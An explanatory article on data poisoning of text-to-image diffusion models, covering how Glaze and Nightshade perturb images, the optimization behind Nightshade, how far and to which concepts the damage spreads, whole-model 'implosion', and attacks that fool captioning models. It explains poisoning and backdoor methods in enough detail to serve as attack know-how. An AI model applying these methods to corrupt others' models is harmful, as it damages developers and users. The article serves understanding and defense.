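# Can an image model trained on poisoned data be repaired, and should tools for poisoning data be released?

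## Image generators, scraped data and data poisoning

Data poisoning is the practice of placing altered examples in a model's training data so that the trained model malfunctions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. Later targets included spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. In 2023 illustrators became able to use the technique at home. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, make small, hard-to-see changes to a picture's pixels before its owner posts it online. A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description (the prompt), learns something false if its developer trains it on the altered picture.

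### How a model learns to draw from captions

The image models discussed here are diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step until nothing of the picture is left. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy version. Once it does this well, it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting the noise it estimates.

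Noising and denoising every pixel is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues moved the work into a compressed space, and by late 2023 almost all leading image generators used their approach. An image encoder first shrinks the picture into a smaller grid of numbers that keeps its content and drops fine detail that people barely notice. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8, for example, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid. The noising and denoising happen on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. The encoder matters a lot for poisoning because two pictures that look the same to a person can have very different encodings.

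Captions enter through a text encoder, which turns the words into lists of numbers (vectors). The denoising network consults these vectors through its cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the picture, with one entry for each position in the grid, while $K$ and $V$ come from the caption. The product $QK^{T}$ scores every position against every word. The length of the vectors, $d$, is used to keep those scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one. A position where the network is forming a hat should put most of its weight on the word "hat", and so draw mainly from that word's information in $V$.

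The whole network trains on one objective:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the compressed picture after $t$ steps of noise, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it. Training reduces the average squared gap between the added noise and this estimate. The formula has no term for whether the caption is true, so if enough pictures of cats have captions about dogs, the network reduces its error by learning to draw a cat for "dog".

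### Where the pictures come from

Learning this way takes hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, too many to caption for the purpose, so developers collect them from the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they assembled what was then the largest public collection. They took images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the short description that browsers show when an image fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. They discarded items with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. Then they scored the rest with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, and dropped every English pair that scored below 0.28 (0.26 for other languages). This step removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images and left about 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in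 English. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, trained it on subsets of these pairs.

The main quality check was an automated estimate of whether each caption matched its picture. It did not cover who made the picture or whether they had agreed to its use, and many artists later found their work in the dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues themselves strongly recommended using the dataset in its released form only for academic research.

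The way LAION distributes its data creates a further weakness. Its files contain web addresses, captions and scores but no images, so each developer has to download the images again, and whoever controls an address by then controls what the developer receives. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites earlier work which found that an attacker who bought expired domains in the index could have controlled 0.01% (about 40,000 images) of a dataset such as LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection.

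### Training from scratch, continued training and fine-tuning

Poisoned data can enter a model at different stages of training, and the chance that it works varies by stage. Training from scratch starts with a network that has learned nothing and produces a base model, the general model from which others are adapted. This is expensive. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU hours and cost $600,000.

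Because of that expense, developers often update an existing model on newly collected data, which is called continued training. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all trained this way from earlier versions, and Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 was trained from version 0.9. Smaller companies do the same with public models, adding data for their own line of business. Each update can introduce poisoned data, even when the original training data was clean.

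Fine-tuning adapts a base model with a much smaller set of examples, such as one artist's works, so that it can reproduce a particular style or object. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pieces are enough to copy an artist's style, and that the process took 18.3 minutes on average on a cheap consumer graphics card. In the first widely known case, a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away on the site.

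The practical difference for a poisoner is what share of the data they can alter. If a copyist downloads 20 of an artist's pictures, the artist may well have altered all of them. In a collection of billions, the same artist's life's work is a tiny share, so to have any effect, each picture has to do far more damage, or many people have to post poisoned pictures aimed at the same target.

### Kinds of poisoning

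NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The poison stays in the trained model and affects whoever uses it afterwards. In an evasion attack, by contrast, someone feeds a misleading input to a finished model, which fools the model on that input without changing the model.

Some poisoning is meant to make a model worse at everything. NIST classifies this as an availability attack, because the goal is to make the system unusable. In an early example, researchers wrote spam emails full of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail, until it was no longer useful. These attacks usually show up in routine performance figures because the drop is large. The equivalent for an image generator is whole-model failure, where the model can't produce a meaningful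 picture even for prompts that nobody targeted.

Other attacks are narrower. Targeted poisoning of a classifier changes its answers on a handful of chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. NIST calls it notoriously hard to defend against. The rough counterpart for image generators corrupts one concept, meaning an object or style that a prompt can name, such as "dog" or "cubism". Because a concept covers an unlimited number of possible prompts, this attack is closer to what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, which targets a whole group of similar inputs.

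A backdoor is different again, because the damage stays hidden until someone supplies a trigger. BadNets introduced the idea in 2017. The attackers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then gave the attackers' chosen label to any picture with the patch. In an image generator, the trigger can be a phrase in the prompt. Users who never type it get normal pictures, whereas a corrupted concept spoils everyday requests. Backdoors in diffusion models have also tended to need more access. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could alter the denoising steps or the training objective, which somebody posting pictures on a portfolio site cannot do.

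All of these can use either dirty-label or clean-label poison. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes dirty-label attacks as those that pair poisoned inputs with labels the attacker chooses. With captioned images, this could be a photograph of a cat with the caption "a dog running in snow". Anyone can make such a pair, but anyone who looks at it can see the mismatch, and a filter like CLIP has a fair chance of catching it. In a clean-label pair, a picture of a dog has a caption about a dog, but a small perturbation to the pixels makes the network being trained encode the picture as if it resembled a cat.

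The literature uses "clean-label" in two slightly different senses. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) quotes an early definition under which the poison must "appear to be labeled correctly according to an expert observer". NIST's definition requires that the attacker have no control over the labels. An image on the web can meet the first definition without meeting the second, because the person who posts a picture often writes its alt-text too. Nightshade meets the first but not obviously the second. The distinction matters when applying expectations from classifiers to image generators. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, but Nightshade needed fewer than its authors' own dirty-label attack.

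### Glaze and Nightshade

Both programs produce clean-label poison, and both come from the group of Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* reports that artists began writing to Zhao and Zheng in 2022. The two had already built Fawkes, a tool that alters photographs to defeat facial recognition, and the artists asked whether it could protect a drawing style. It couldn't, so the group wrote a new tool.

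Glaze is a program for artists who fear that image models will imitate their style. It computes a "style cloak", a small perturbation that shifts a picture's encoding towards another style while the picture looks much the same to people. A realistic charcoal portrait, for example, might be encoded as an abstract in the style of Jackson Pollock. If someone fine-tunes a model on a set of cloaked portraits and asks for a new one in the artist's style, the result is in a recognizably different style. In tests by Shan and colleagues, 93% of the artists surveyed rated the protection successful, and 87.2% still did when only a quarter of an artist's online work was cloaked.

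Those figures come from Glaze's makers, a team at the University of Chicago, and are for models from early 2023. On the project's website, the team lists two published attacks on Glaze, warns that it is not a permanent solution, and says it does little for styles that base models can already imitate, such as impressionism. Glaze also cannot help with pictures that a copyist already has in unprotected form.

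Unlike Glaze, Nightshade is designed to corrupt a concept in the base model, so the damage reaches all of the model's users, including people who have never heard of the artist. Glaze is poorly suited to this. When Shan and colleagues adapted it to attack a concept in a base model, they needed about 800 poison images, roughly as many as with plain mislabelling, compared with about 100 for Nightshade. Nightshade also has a different purpose. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), its developers said their goal was to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data until licensing becomes a viable alternative, and that they did not set out to break models. Whatever their intent, Nightshade works as a deterrent only if it can do real damage.

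Nightshade alone does not protect artists against imitation. On the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page (2024), the developers advise artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade but not Glaze. They recommend running Nightshade first and Glaze second, although using both leaves more visible marks on the picture.

The group published the Glaze paper in February 2023 and released the program in March. In August it added WebGlaze, a free online version for artists without a powerful computer. The Nightshade paper followed in October 2023. The group released the application on January 18, 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The group later released Glaze 2.1 in response to an attack from June 2024, and the current version, 2.2, supports newer Nvidia graphics cards. But Nightshade is still at version 1.0 on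 Windows and 1.0.2 on the Mac, a bug fix from April 2024. Its published results come from tests on image generators of 2023 and can't be assumed to apply to the models of 2026.

The idea of poisoning training data has spread well beyond illustration. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a "poison AI" movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless, with a large risk of collateral damage. The pressing question for a developer whose model has already been trained on poisoned data is whether the damage can be undone for less than the price of retraining. The question for people who write poisoning tools is what changes once thousands of strangers can run the program, or read its code and adapt it. There is also the question of who is responsible for the integrity of the training data, since the artist had the right to alter the picture and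 the developer downloaded it with a few billion others after little more than an automated check that the caption fitted.

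## How poisoned images change what a model draws

In earlier work on classifiers, attackers typically needed poison to make up close to 20% of the training set. In a collection of 600 million images, that would be 120 million. Nightshade needs far fewer poison images because it targets one concept at a time, and even a huge dataset has few pictures of most concepts.

### How few pictures a concept has

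Shan and colleagues call this scarcity concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a commonly used training set of about 600 million of the better-looking images from LAION-5B. For each concept, they counted the images whose captions mention it. Over 92% of concepts were each mentioned in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000.

A caption about a puppy also teaches a model something about dogs, so Shan and colleagues made a second count that included images of closely related concepts. The shares rose, but over 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the dataset, or at most 1.2 million images.

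These small shares matter because each captioned picture mainly changes how the network responds to the words in its caption. A captioned picture of a boat has almost no effect on what the network draws for "dog". Only clean images of the poisoned concept and its close relatives do much to counteract the poison, so adding another hundred million pictures of boats and kitchens to the dataset would barely help to correct what the network draws for "dog".

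### From a dog picture to a poison image

Suppose someone wants a model to draw cats when users ask for dogs. They need a set of captioned dog pictures and a public image generator, but not access to the developer's model or control over its training. Nightshade works in three steps.

The program first turns each caption into a vector with a text encoder and measures how closely its direction matches that of the vector for "dog". It keeps the 5,000 closest matches and picks from them at random, which makes it harder for a developer to work out which captions the attacker used. A short caption like "a dog on a lawn" scores much higher than "a family at the beach with their dog at sunset", which would make weak poison because much of its effect would be on how the model draws families, beaches and sunsets.

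Next, the program prompts the image generator with "a photo of a cat", or with "a painting in the style of" something if the false concept is a style. The results are called anchor images, which nobody posts online and which serve only as targets for the last step. They are more useful than photographs of real cats because a generator given the same plain prompt repeatedly tends to produce typical, similar-looking cats, while real photographs can show cats half hidden under sofas or seen from behind.

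In the last step, the program takes the real dog picture that belongs to each chosen caption and searches for a perturbation that brings its encoding close to that of an anchor:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert F(x_t+\delta)-F(x_a)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the dog picture, $x_a$ is the anchor image of a cat, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $F$ is the image encoder of the public generator. The first term is the squared distance between the encodings of the altered dog picture and the cat image, so it shrinks as the two encodings become more alike.

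The second term keeps the change hard to see. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, here the dog picture before and after the change, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.07. Below that limit the term is zero. Above it, the term grows with the visible difference, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight in the sum. The program adjusts $\delta$ in small steps until the sum stops falling, then saves the altered picture with its original, truthful caption.

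The two terms conflict. Moving the encoding all the way to the cat would usually take changes anyone could see, so the program moves it as close as the limit allows. A higher limit makes the poison stronger but leaves more visible marks on the artwork.

Since the denoising network trains on encoded pictures, it receives something close to the encoding of a cat, paired with the word "dog".

There is some doubt about how close it gets. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, found that pictures treated with Glaze and Nightshade stayed grouped by what they show, with smaller groups according to the protection used. They describe the effect as "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". On that description, a treated picture of a dog is still grouped with other dog pictures, but with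 a regular pattern added.

Martin and colleagues' findings do not refute the account of Shan and colleagues, because they concern the features of a program that detects and removes perturbations. Nightshade changes how the encoder of an image generator represents a picture, and one network can represent a picture as similar to dogs while another represents it as similar to cats. Clean-label poison depends on this kind of difference. Still, the findings are a reason not to take "the network sees a cat" too literally.

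### Why consistent poison outweighs varied clean images

Even for a concept with few training images, clean images outnumber poisoned ones many times over. The poisoned images can still determine what the model draws because training adds up the effects of individual images, and those effects can reinforce each other or cancel out.

Each training image pushes the network's weights in the direction that would reduce the error on that image. Clean pictures of dogs push in many directions because one may show a terrier from behind, another a cartoon dog, and another a litter of puppies in long grass. These pictures share some of the features that make a dog but differ in nearly everything else, and the pushes from those differences mostly cancel. If the model can already draw dogs, its error on clean dog pictures is also fairly small, so each one pushes only weakly.

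Nightshade's poisoned images all have captions focused on "dog" and encodings close to those of the same sort of cat, so training on them changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction. The changes are also large, because a model that draws dogs properly makes a large error when the training target resembles a cat.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each clean image pushes the model by one unit in a direction unrelated to the others. The combined push of $n$ such images has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, or about 48 units for 2,260 images. If $n$ poison images each push by one unit in the same direction, their combined push is $n$ units, so 48 of them would match the entire clean set. Real dog pictures have things in common, so their combined push is stronger than this, but the example shows why the number of images is a poor measure of their influence.

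### What Shan and colleagues tested

They ran their experiments on four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on about a million captioned images. The other three were existing models, all current in 2023, which they trained further on 100,000 images each: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, a generator from a research group at Stability AI.

Shan and colleagues targeted 121 concepts, made up of 91 everyday objects such as "dog" and "boat" and 30 art styles such as "cubism" and "anime". After training a model on poisoned data, they prompted it for the poisoned concept and used a CLIP classifier to label the pictures. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that failed to show the requested concept. An attack meant to turn dogs into cats therefore counts as a success even if the model draws a muddled animal that looks like neither.

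Because automated labels can be wrong, the researchers also recruited 185 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately the prompt described each generated image. They counted the attack as successful when an image received one of the two lowest ratings.

Plain mislabelling, the baseline, took 500 to 1,000 poison images to corrupt each concept, while Nightshade took about 100. Poisoned versions of SDXL drew cows for "car", cakes for "hat" and toasters for "handbag".

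The advantage of perturbed images over mislabelled ones is a little surprising. A mislabelled photograph of a cat already has the encoding of a cat, while a perturbed dog picture only comes near it, so the perturbation should, if anything, weaken the poison. The improvement must come mostly from the choice of captions and the uniform anchors. The perturbation mainly helps the poison get past anyone who checks whether pictures and captions agree.

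A user can't avoid the damage by writing a more elaborate prompt. Shan and colleagues tried prompts that put the poisoned subject in a rainforest, showed it from behind, changed its color or asked for it in the style of Van Gogh, and the attack success rate stayed around 90%. Two poisoned concepts can also take effect in the same picture. If a model has been poisoned to draw cats for "dog" and to use another style for "fantasy art", a prompt for a dog in fantasy art produces a cat in that other style.

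### How many poison images it takes

The number of poison images needed depends on how many clean images they have to outweigh. Shan and colleagues found that, on average, an attack succeeded once the number of poison images reached about 2% of the number of clean images related to the targeted concept.

In the model trained from scratch, the 121 concepts had an average of 2,260 related clean images each. At 2% of that number, a typical concept would need about 45 poison images. A niche style with 500 related images would need 10, which one illustrator with a modest portfolio could supply.

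In LAION-Aesthetic, 92% of concepts have at most 1.2 million related images. If the 2% average held at that scale, poisoning a concept with 1.2 million related images would take 24,000 poison images, far more than the well-known figure of 100. This is an extrapolation, because Shan and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on all 600 million images. But it suggests that 100 poison images threaten a small model, or an update with a limited amount of new data, much more than they threaten a large base model trained from scratch.

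An update may contain only a few hundred new pictures of dogs, but the poison must also undo what the model learned about dogs in earlier training. The 2% relation is based on the number of clean images in the training data, so it is at best a rough guide to how much poison is needed to undo that earlier learning.

### When the attacker and the developer use different models

An artist rarely knows which model someone will train on their work, or which image encoder that model uses. Shan and colleagues therefore made poisoned images with each of their four models and used each set to attack all four.

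When Shan and colleagues made the poison with the same model they attacked, the attack success rate was around 90%. The rate usually fell when the models differed, but it stayed at 72% or higher in every pairing. It was lowest when they used poison made with the small model trained from scratch against SDXL. Poison made with SDXL worked best against other models, which they attribute to SDXL being the stronger model and so producing features that generalize better.

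Encoders trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, which explains much of why the poison carries over between models. It does not fully explain the result for DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly and has no compressed space for a poisoned encoding to enter. The perturbation seems to alter something that networks of that period commonly responded to, not just something specific to one encoder. All four models came out within about a year of each other, however, so the pairings can't show how well the poison would carry over to a design from several years later.

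### Bleed-through to related concepts

Poisoning the training images for "dog" also damages what the model draws for "puppy" and "wolf". A text encoder gives related words similar vectors, and the cross-attention layers apply the same weights to every vector. When poisoned images change those weights so that the vector for "dog" produces a cat, the similar vector for "puppy" produces much the same error.

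Shan and colleagues measured how far the poisoning spreads to other concepts. They grouped 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's output and calculated the attack success rate for each group.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poison images | 200 poison images | 300 poison images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the poisoned concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
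| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 100 poison images, the five closest concepts did almost as badly as the target, and another 13 failed more than half the time. Once the target is close to ruined, more poison mainly spreads the damage to other concepts. Tripling the number of poison images added 12 points for the target but 33 points for the 52 concepts at a distance of 6 to 9.

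The 1,929 most distant concepts hardly changed. Their failure rate of 5% or 6% may not be a sign of damage, because in similar tests in 2025, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to show the requested concept about 9% of the time.

Poisoning one concept can also damage others linked to it culturally as well as visually. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL, the model also failed on prompts for a dragon, a castle from *The Lord of the Rings* and a painting by the American fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan. None of those prompts contains the poisoned phrase, so a filter that blocks the phrase would not have caught them.

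Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found bleed-through in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, which studied whether an attacker could poison a model so that a harmless prompt such as "a photo of a cat" yields an unsafe image. The attack worked, but it spread to prompts they had not targeted, and they identified similarity between concepts as an important cause. This spread makes the attack harder to hide, because people who never use the targeted prompt start to see unsafe images. It helps someone who uses Nightshade as a deterrent, though, because the poison still does harm if users ask for a close synonym.

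Poisoning "dog" can also affect prompts that don't contain the word, so a developer who tests only "dog" would miss most of the affected prompts. When people poison many concepts in one model, the combined damage can reach prompts that nobody targeted. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) later confirmed this failure and tried to explain it.

### Poison in newer models

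Image generators have changed since these experiments. FLUX, a family of models from the German company Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion parameters, compared with 2.6 billion in SDXL. It replaces the older denoising network, called a U-Net, with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Developers have also largely stopped relying on alt-text. They now often write new captions for their training images using a vision-language model, which produces text about pictures.

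Automatic captioning discards the attacker's captions, which Nightshade chooses carefully in its first step. It probably doesn't make the poison completely harmless, because a Nightshade picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people and to standard classifiers. A captioning model will therefore likely mention a dog, which is the word the attack depends on, though the new caption may be longer and less focused.

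Captioning models also give poisoners a new target. In 2025 researchers published an attack that perturbs a picture so that the captioning model describes something else, such as a cat when the photograph shows a statue. The altered picture does not need to fool the image generator's encoder, because the false caption makes the pair work as ordinary mislabelled data. Three widely used open captioning models gave the intended false caption to about 91% of the altered pictures in one of the two datasets tested and about 72% in the other.

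The researchers then trained image generators on the resulting pairs. They poisoned 25 concepts at once, with 125 images per concept, and compared the results with those from training on unaltered pictures that they had mislabelled by hand.

| Model | Attack success rate, perturbed pictures with false automatic captions | Attack success rate, unaltered pictures mislabelled by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
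| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

Despite its size and newer architecture, FLUX was not visibly harder to poison with false pairs than the older models. Each figure is based on only ten generated images per concept, so the small differences between models mean little.

Much smaller amounts of poison also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack success rate was 58% with 25 images per concept and 82% with 50. The perturbed pictures produced a larger training error there than the hand-mislabelled ones did. The researchers suspect that the larger error forces larger changes to the weights and makes the perturbed pictures more potent. The perturbation may therefore strengthen the poison somewhat as well as hide it. But the perturbed pictures' advantage was tiny in SDXL and absent in FLUX.

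These counts are much lower than the 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images that Shan and colleagues needed, but the training sets were very different. The lower counts come from models updated on just 12,500 images. Poisoning 25 concepts with 125 images each takes 3,125 images, a quarter of that total. Shan and colleagues used 100,000 images for each update and poisoned one concept at a time. The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of poisoning depends on the ratio of poisoned images to related clean ones.

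The researchers also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on a less extreme mixture of about 500,000 images, of which 12,500, or 2.5%, were poison. With 500 poison images for each concept, the attack success rate was 97%. They could afford only one such run, and half a million images is a very small training set for a commercial generator.

The attack also had some success against commercial captioning services, even though the researchers could not see inside them. Microsoft's service gave 42% of the altered pictures the intended false caption, and Google's gave 45%. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures that had received the false captions, the attack success rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

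This supports the idea of concept sparsity on a more recent design, since a few false pairs can still ruin a concept. It doesn't establish that Nightshade's perturbations work on that design. They depend on shifting how a picture is encoded, and FLUX has a newer image encoder that keeps more information about each part of the picture than the encoders of the early Stable Diffusion models. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of Nightshade images on FLUX or a later generator.

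The strongest recent evidence against Nightshade is a method that detects and removes the perturbation from images before training. The University of Cambridge (2025) reported that the international group of researchers who developed it had found weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade so serious that neither tool can reliably stop a model from training on an artist's work. The method does not repair a model that has already learned to draw cats for "dog".

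## When a whole model becomes unusable

A model that draws cats when asked for dogs can still draw boats well, and many users may never notice the fault. The damage can stay within one concept, spread to related concepts or reach the whole model. A developer's decision to repair, restrict or discard the model should depend on how far the damage spreads, and so does the meaning of "unusable".

### Three degrees of damage

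A single concept is unusable when most pictures generated for it fail to show it. Shan and colleagues' clean models failed less than 8% of the time, so a failure rate of 80% or 90% is easy to recognize. The attack success rate understates the harm because it counts any recognizable dog as a success for the model, even one with six legs. Among pictures that did show the right concept, human raters found 40% usable after 25 poison images and 20% after 50. If only one concept is poisoned, the developer could still block that word and sell the model.

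Bleed-through makes a whole subject area unusable. Shan and colleagues poisoned 28 art styles and then prompted for 195 artists known for those styles, without naming the style. This is like asking for "a painting by Picasso" after someone has poisoned "cubism". With 200 poison images per style, between 91% and 96% of the pictures failed, depending on the model. A games studio that needs fantasy art would have no use for a model with that style poisoned, but a furniture shop might still find the model useful.

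A poisoner can also widen this damage with almost no loss of effect on the target. Shan and colleagues chose captions close in meaning to the target, whether or not they contained the target word. With 100 poison images, the failure rate for moderately distant concepts rose from 22% to 32%, while the target failed about as often as before.

After a whole-model failure, prompts on any subject can produce bad images, so blocking particular words doesn't help. No agreed score defines an unusable model, but a developer can reasonably ask whether anyone would choose the model over its previous version, or over a free model several years old.

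### Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once

Shan and colleagues tested for this by poisoning many concepts in the same copy of SDXL. They picked nouns at random from the training data and added 100 poison images for each. They then had the model generate 20,000 pictures from captions in MSCOCO, a standard image collection, and scored the results in two ways.

The alignment score is CLIP's estimate of how well a picture fits its prompt, based on how closely the vectors for the two point in the same direction. The scale is narrow in practice, with clean SDXL scoring 0.33 and random noise 0.20.

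The other measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), ignores the prompts and compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones. A separate network extracts a list of features from every picture, and FID compares the averages and the spread of those features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, which describe how the features vary together. A lower FID is better, and identical groups score zero. The values depend on the network that extracts the features, so they are only useful for comparisons within one test.

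For comparison, the researchers scored random noise and AttnGAN, a text-to-image model from 2017. They repeated the experiment on the small model they had trained from scratch.

| Model | Poisoned concepts | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
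| Trained from scratch | 100 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch | 250 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| AttnGAN (2017) | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 100 poisoned concepts, SDXL was still slightly better than AttnGAN. With 250, it was worse on both measures, and its scores had moved about 70% of the way from their clean values to those of random noise. With 500, they had moved more than 90% of the way, and SDXL's pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" looked like noise, although nobody had targeted those prompts. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts to fall to the alignment score that SDXL had at 250.

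Some of this could be ordinary bleed-through adding up. Each target had about 18 badly damaged neighbors among the 2,000 concepts measured. At that rate, if concepts were evenly spaced, poisoning 250 random targets would leave about 90% of all concepts with at least one poisoned neighbor. Real concepts cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but bleed-through could still damage a large part of the vocabulary.

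It doesn't easily explain the noise, though, because a model with a few poisoned concepts draws a recognizable picture of the wrong thing. Shan and colleagues suggested that the noise arises because these models start a picture with coarse features, such as "a medium-sized animal", and refine them into something specific, such as a dog. Each attack would slightly damage coarse features that many concepts share, and enough attacks would ruin them.

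### Why the failure spreads

*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, by members of the same Chicago group, offers a more formal explanation of whole-model failure, which it calls "implosion." It looks for the cause in the cross-attention layers.

The researchers mapped which parts of an image a model links to a given word. In a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the map for "bird" showed the outline of a bird. After they poisoned "bird" with chandeliers, it showed a chandelier. When they poisoned hundreds of concepts, the maps for untargeted words such as "seashell" and "balloon" became scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for both words became nearly identical, so the model no longer linked each word to its own part of the picture.

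To explain this, they describe training as an attempt to align two graphs. The points in one graph are encoded texts, and the points in the other are encoded pictures. Lines between the points in each graph record how similar they are. The model has to learn which picture point belongs to each text point, using captioned training images as examples. Two rules of thumb help it do this. A text should go with a picture that a general-purpose measure already rates as close to it, and similar texts should go with similar pictures.

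Poisoned examples break both rules. The paper measures by how much with a quantity called alignment difficulty:

$$AD=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{i}D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-w}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

The dataset has $N$ pairs, each with a picture $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$. The first sum adds up the distance $D$ between each picture and its own caption, so a picture of a chandelier with a caption about a bird increases it. The second sum takes every two pairs and compares the distance between their pictures with the distance between their captions. It grows when both captions describe birds but one picture shows a sparrow and the other a chandelier. The weight $w$, which the researchers set to 0.8, makes the first sum count for more.

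Poisoning one concept barely changes the difficulty. With 40 poison images among 50,000, it can rise by at most about 0.0006 from its clean-data value of 0.441. The model can therefore learn the poisoned data about as easily as clean data, and it learns that birds look like chandeliers without losing anything else.

With many poisoned concepts, the small increases add up. For a simplified case in which concepts are clearly separate from each other, the researchers prove that the poison can be arranged so that difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that beyond some level the model can't fit all the conflicting examples and instead learns a weighted average of the pictures linked to each text. The average of the encodings of a boat, a teapot and a lawn may not encode any picture, which would explain the noise. The conjecture is unproven, and the theory doesn't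 predict the level at which a model fails.

### How well the theory fits the experiments

To test it, the researchers updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned images, with 40 poison images for each targeted concept. They prompted the model for 1,000 common objects, half of which they had not targeted. A picture counted as usable if CLIP rated it close enough to the prompt and another program rated it attractive enough.

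| Poisoned concepts | Poison as a share of the update | Difficulty, mislabelled images | Usable pictures | Difficulty, Nightshade images | Usable pictures |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

The damage reached concepts that nobody had targeted. When 500 concepts were poisoned with Nightshade, 55% of the pictures of untargeted objects matched their prompts, slightly fewer than the 58% for targeted ones. Poisoning 500 less common nouns with mislabelled images harmed untargeted concepts about as much as poisoning the 500 most common nouns.

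But nearly half of the pictures were still usable at the highest dose of Nightshade images. "Implosion" in this experiment means a severe loss of quality, short of the near-total failure that Shan and colleagues saw in SDXL with 100 poison images per concept.

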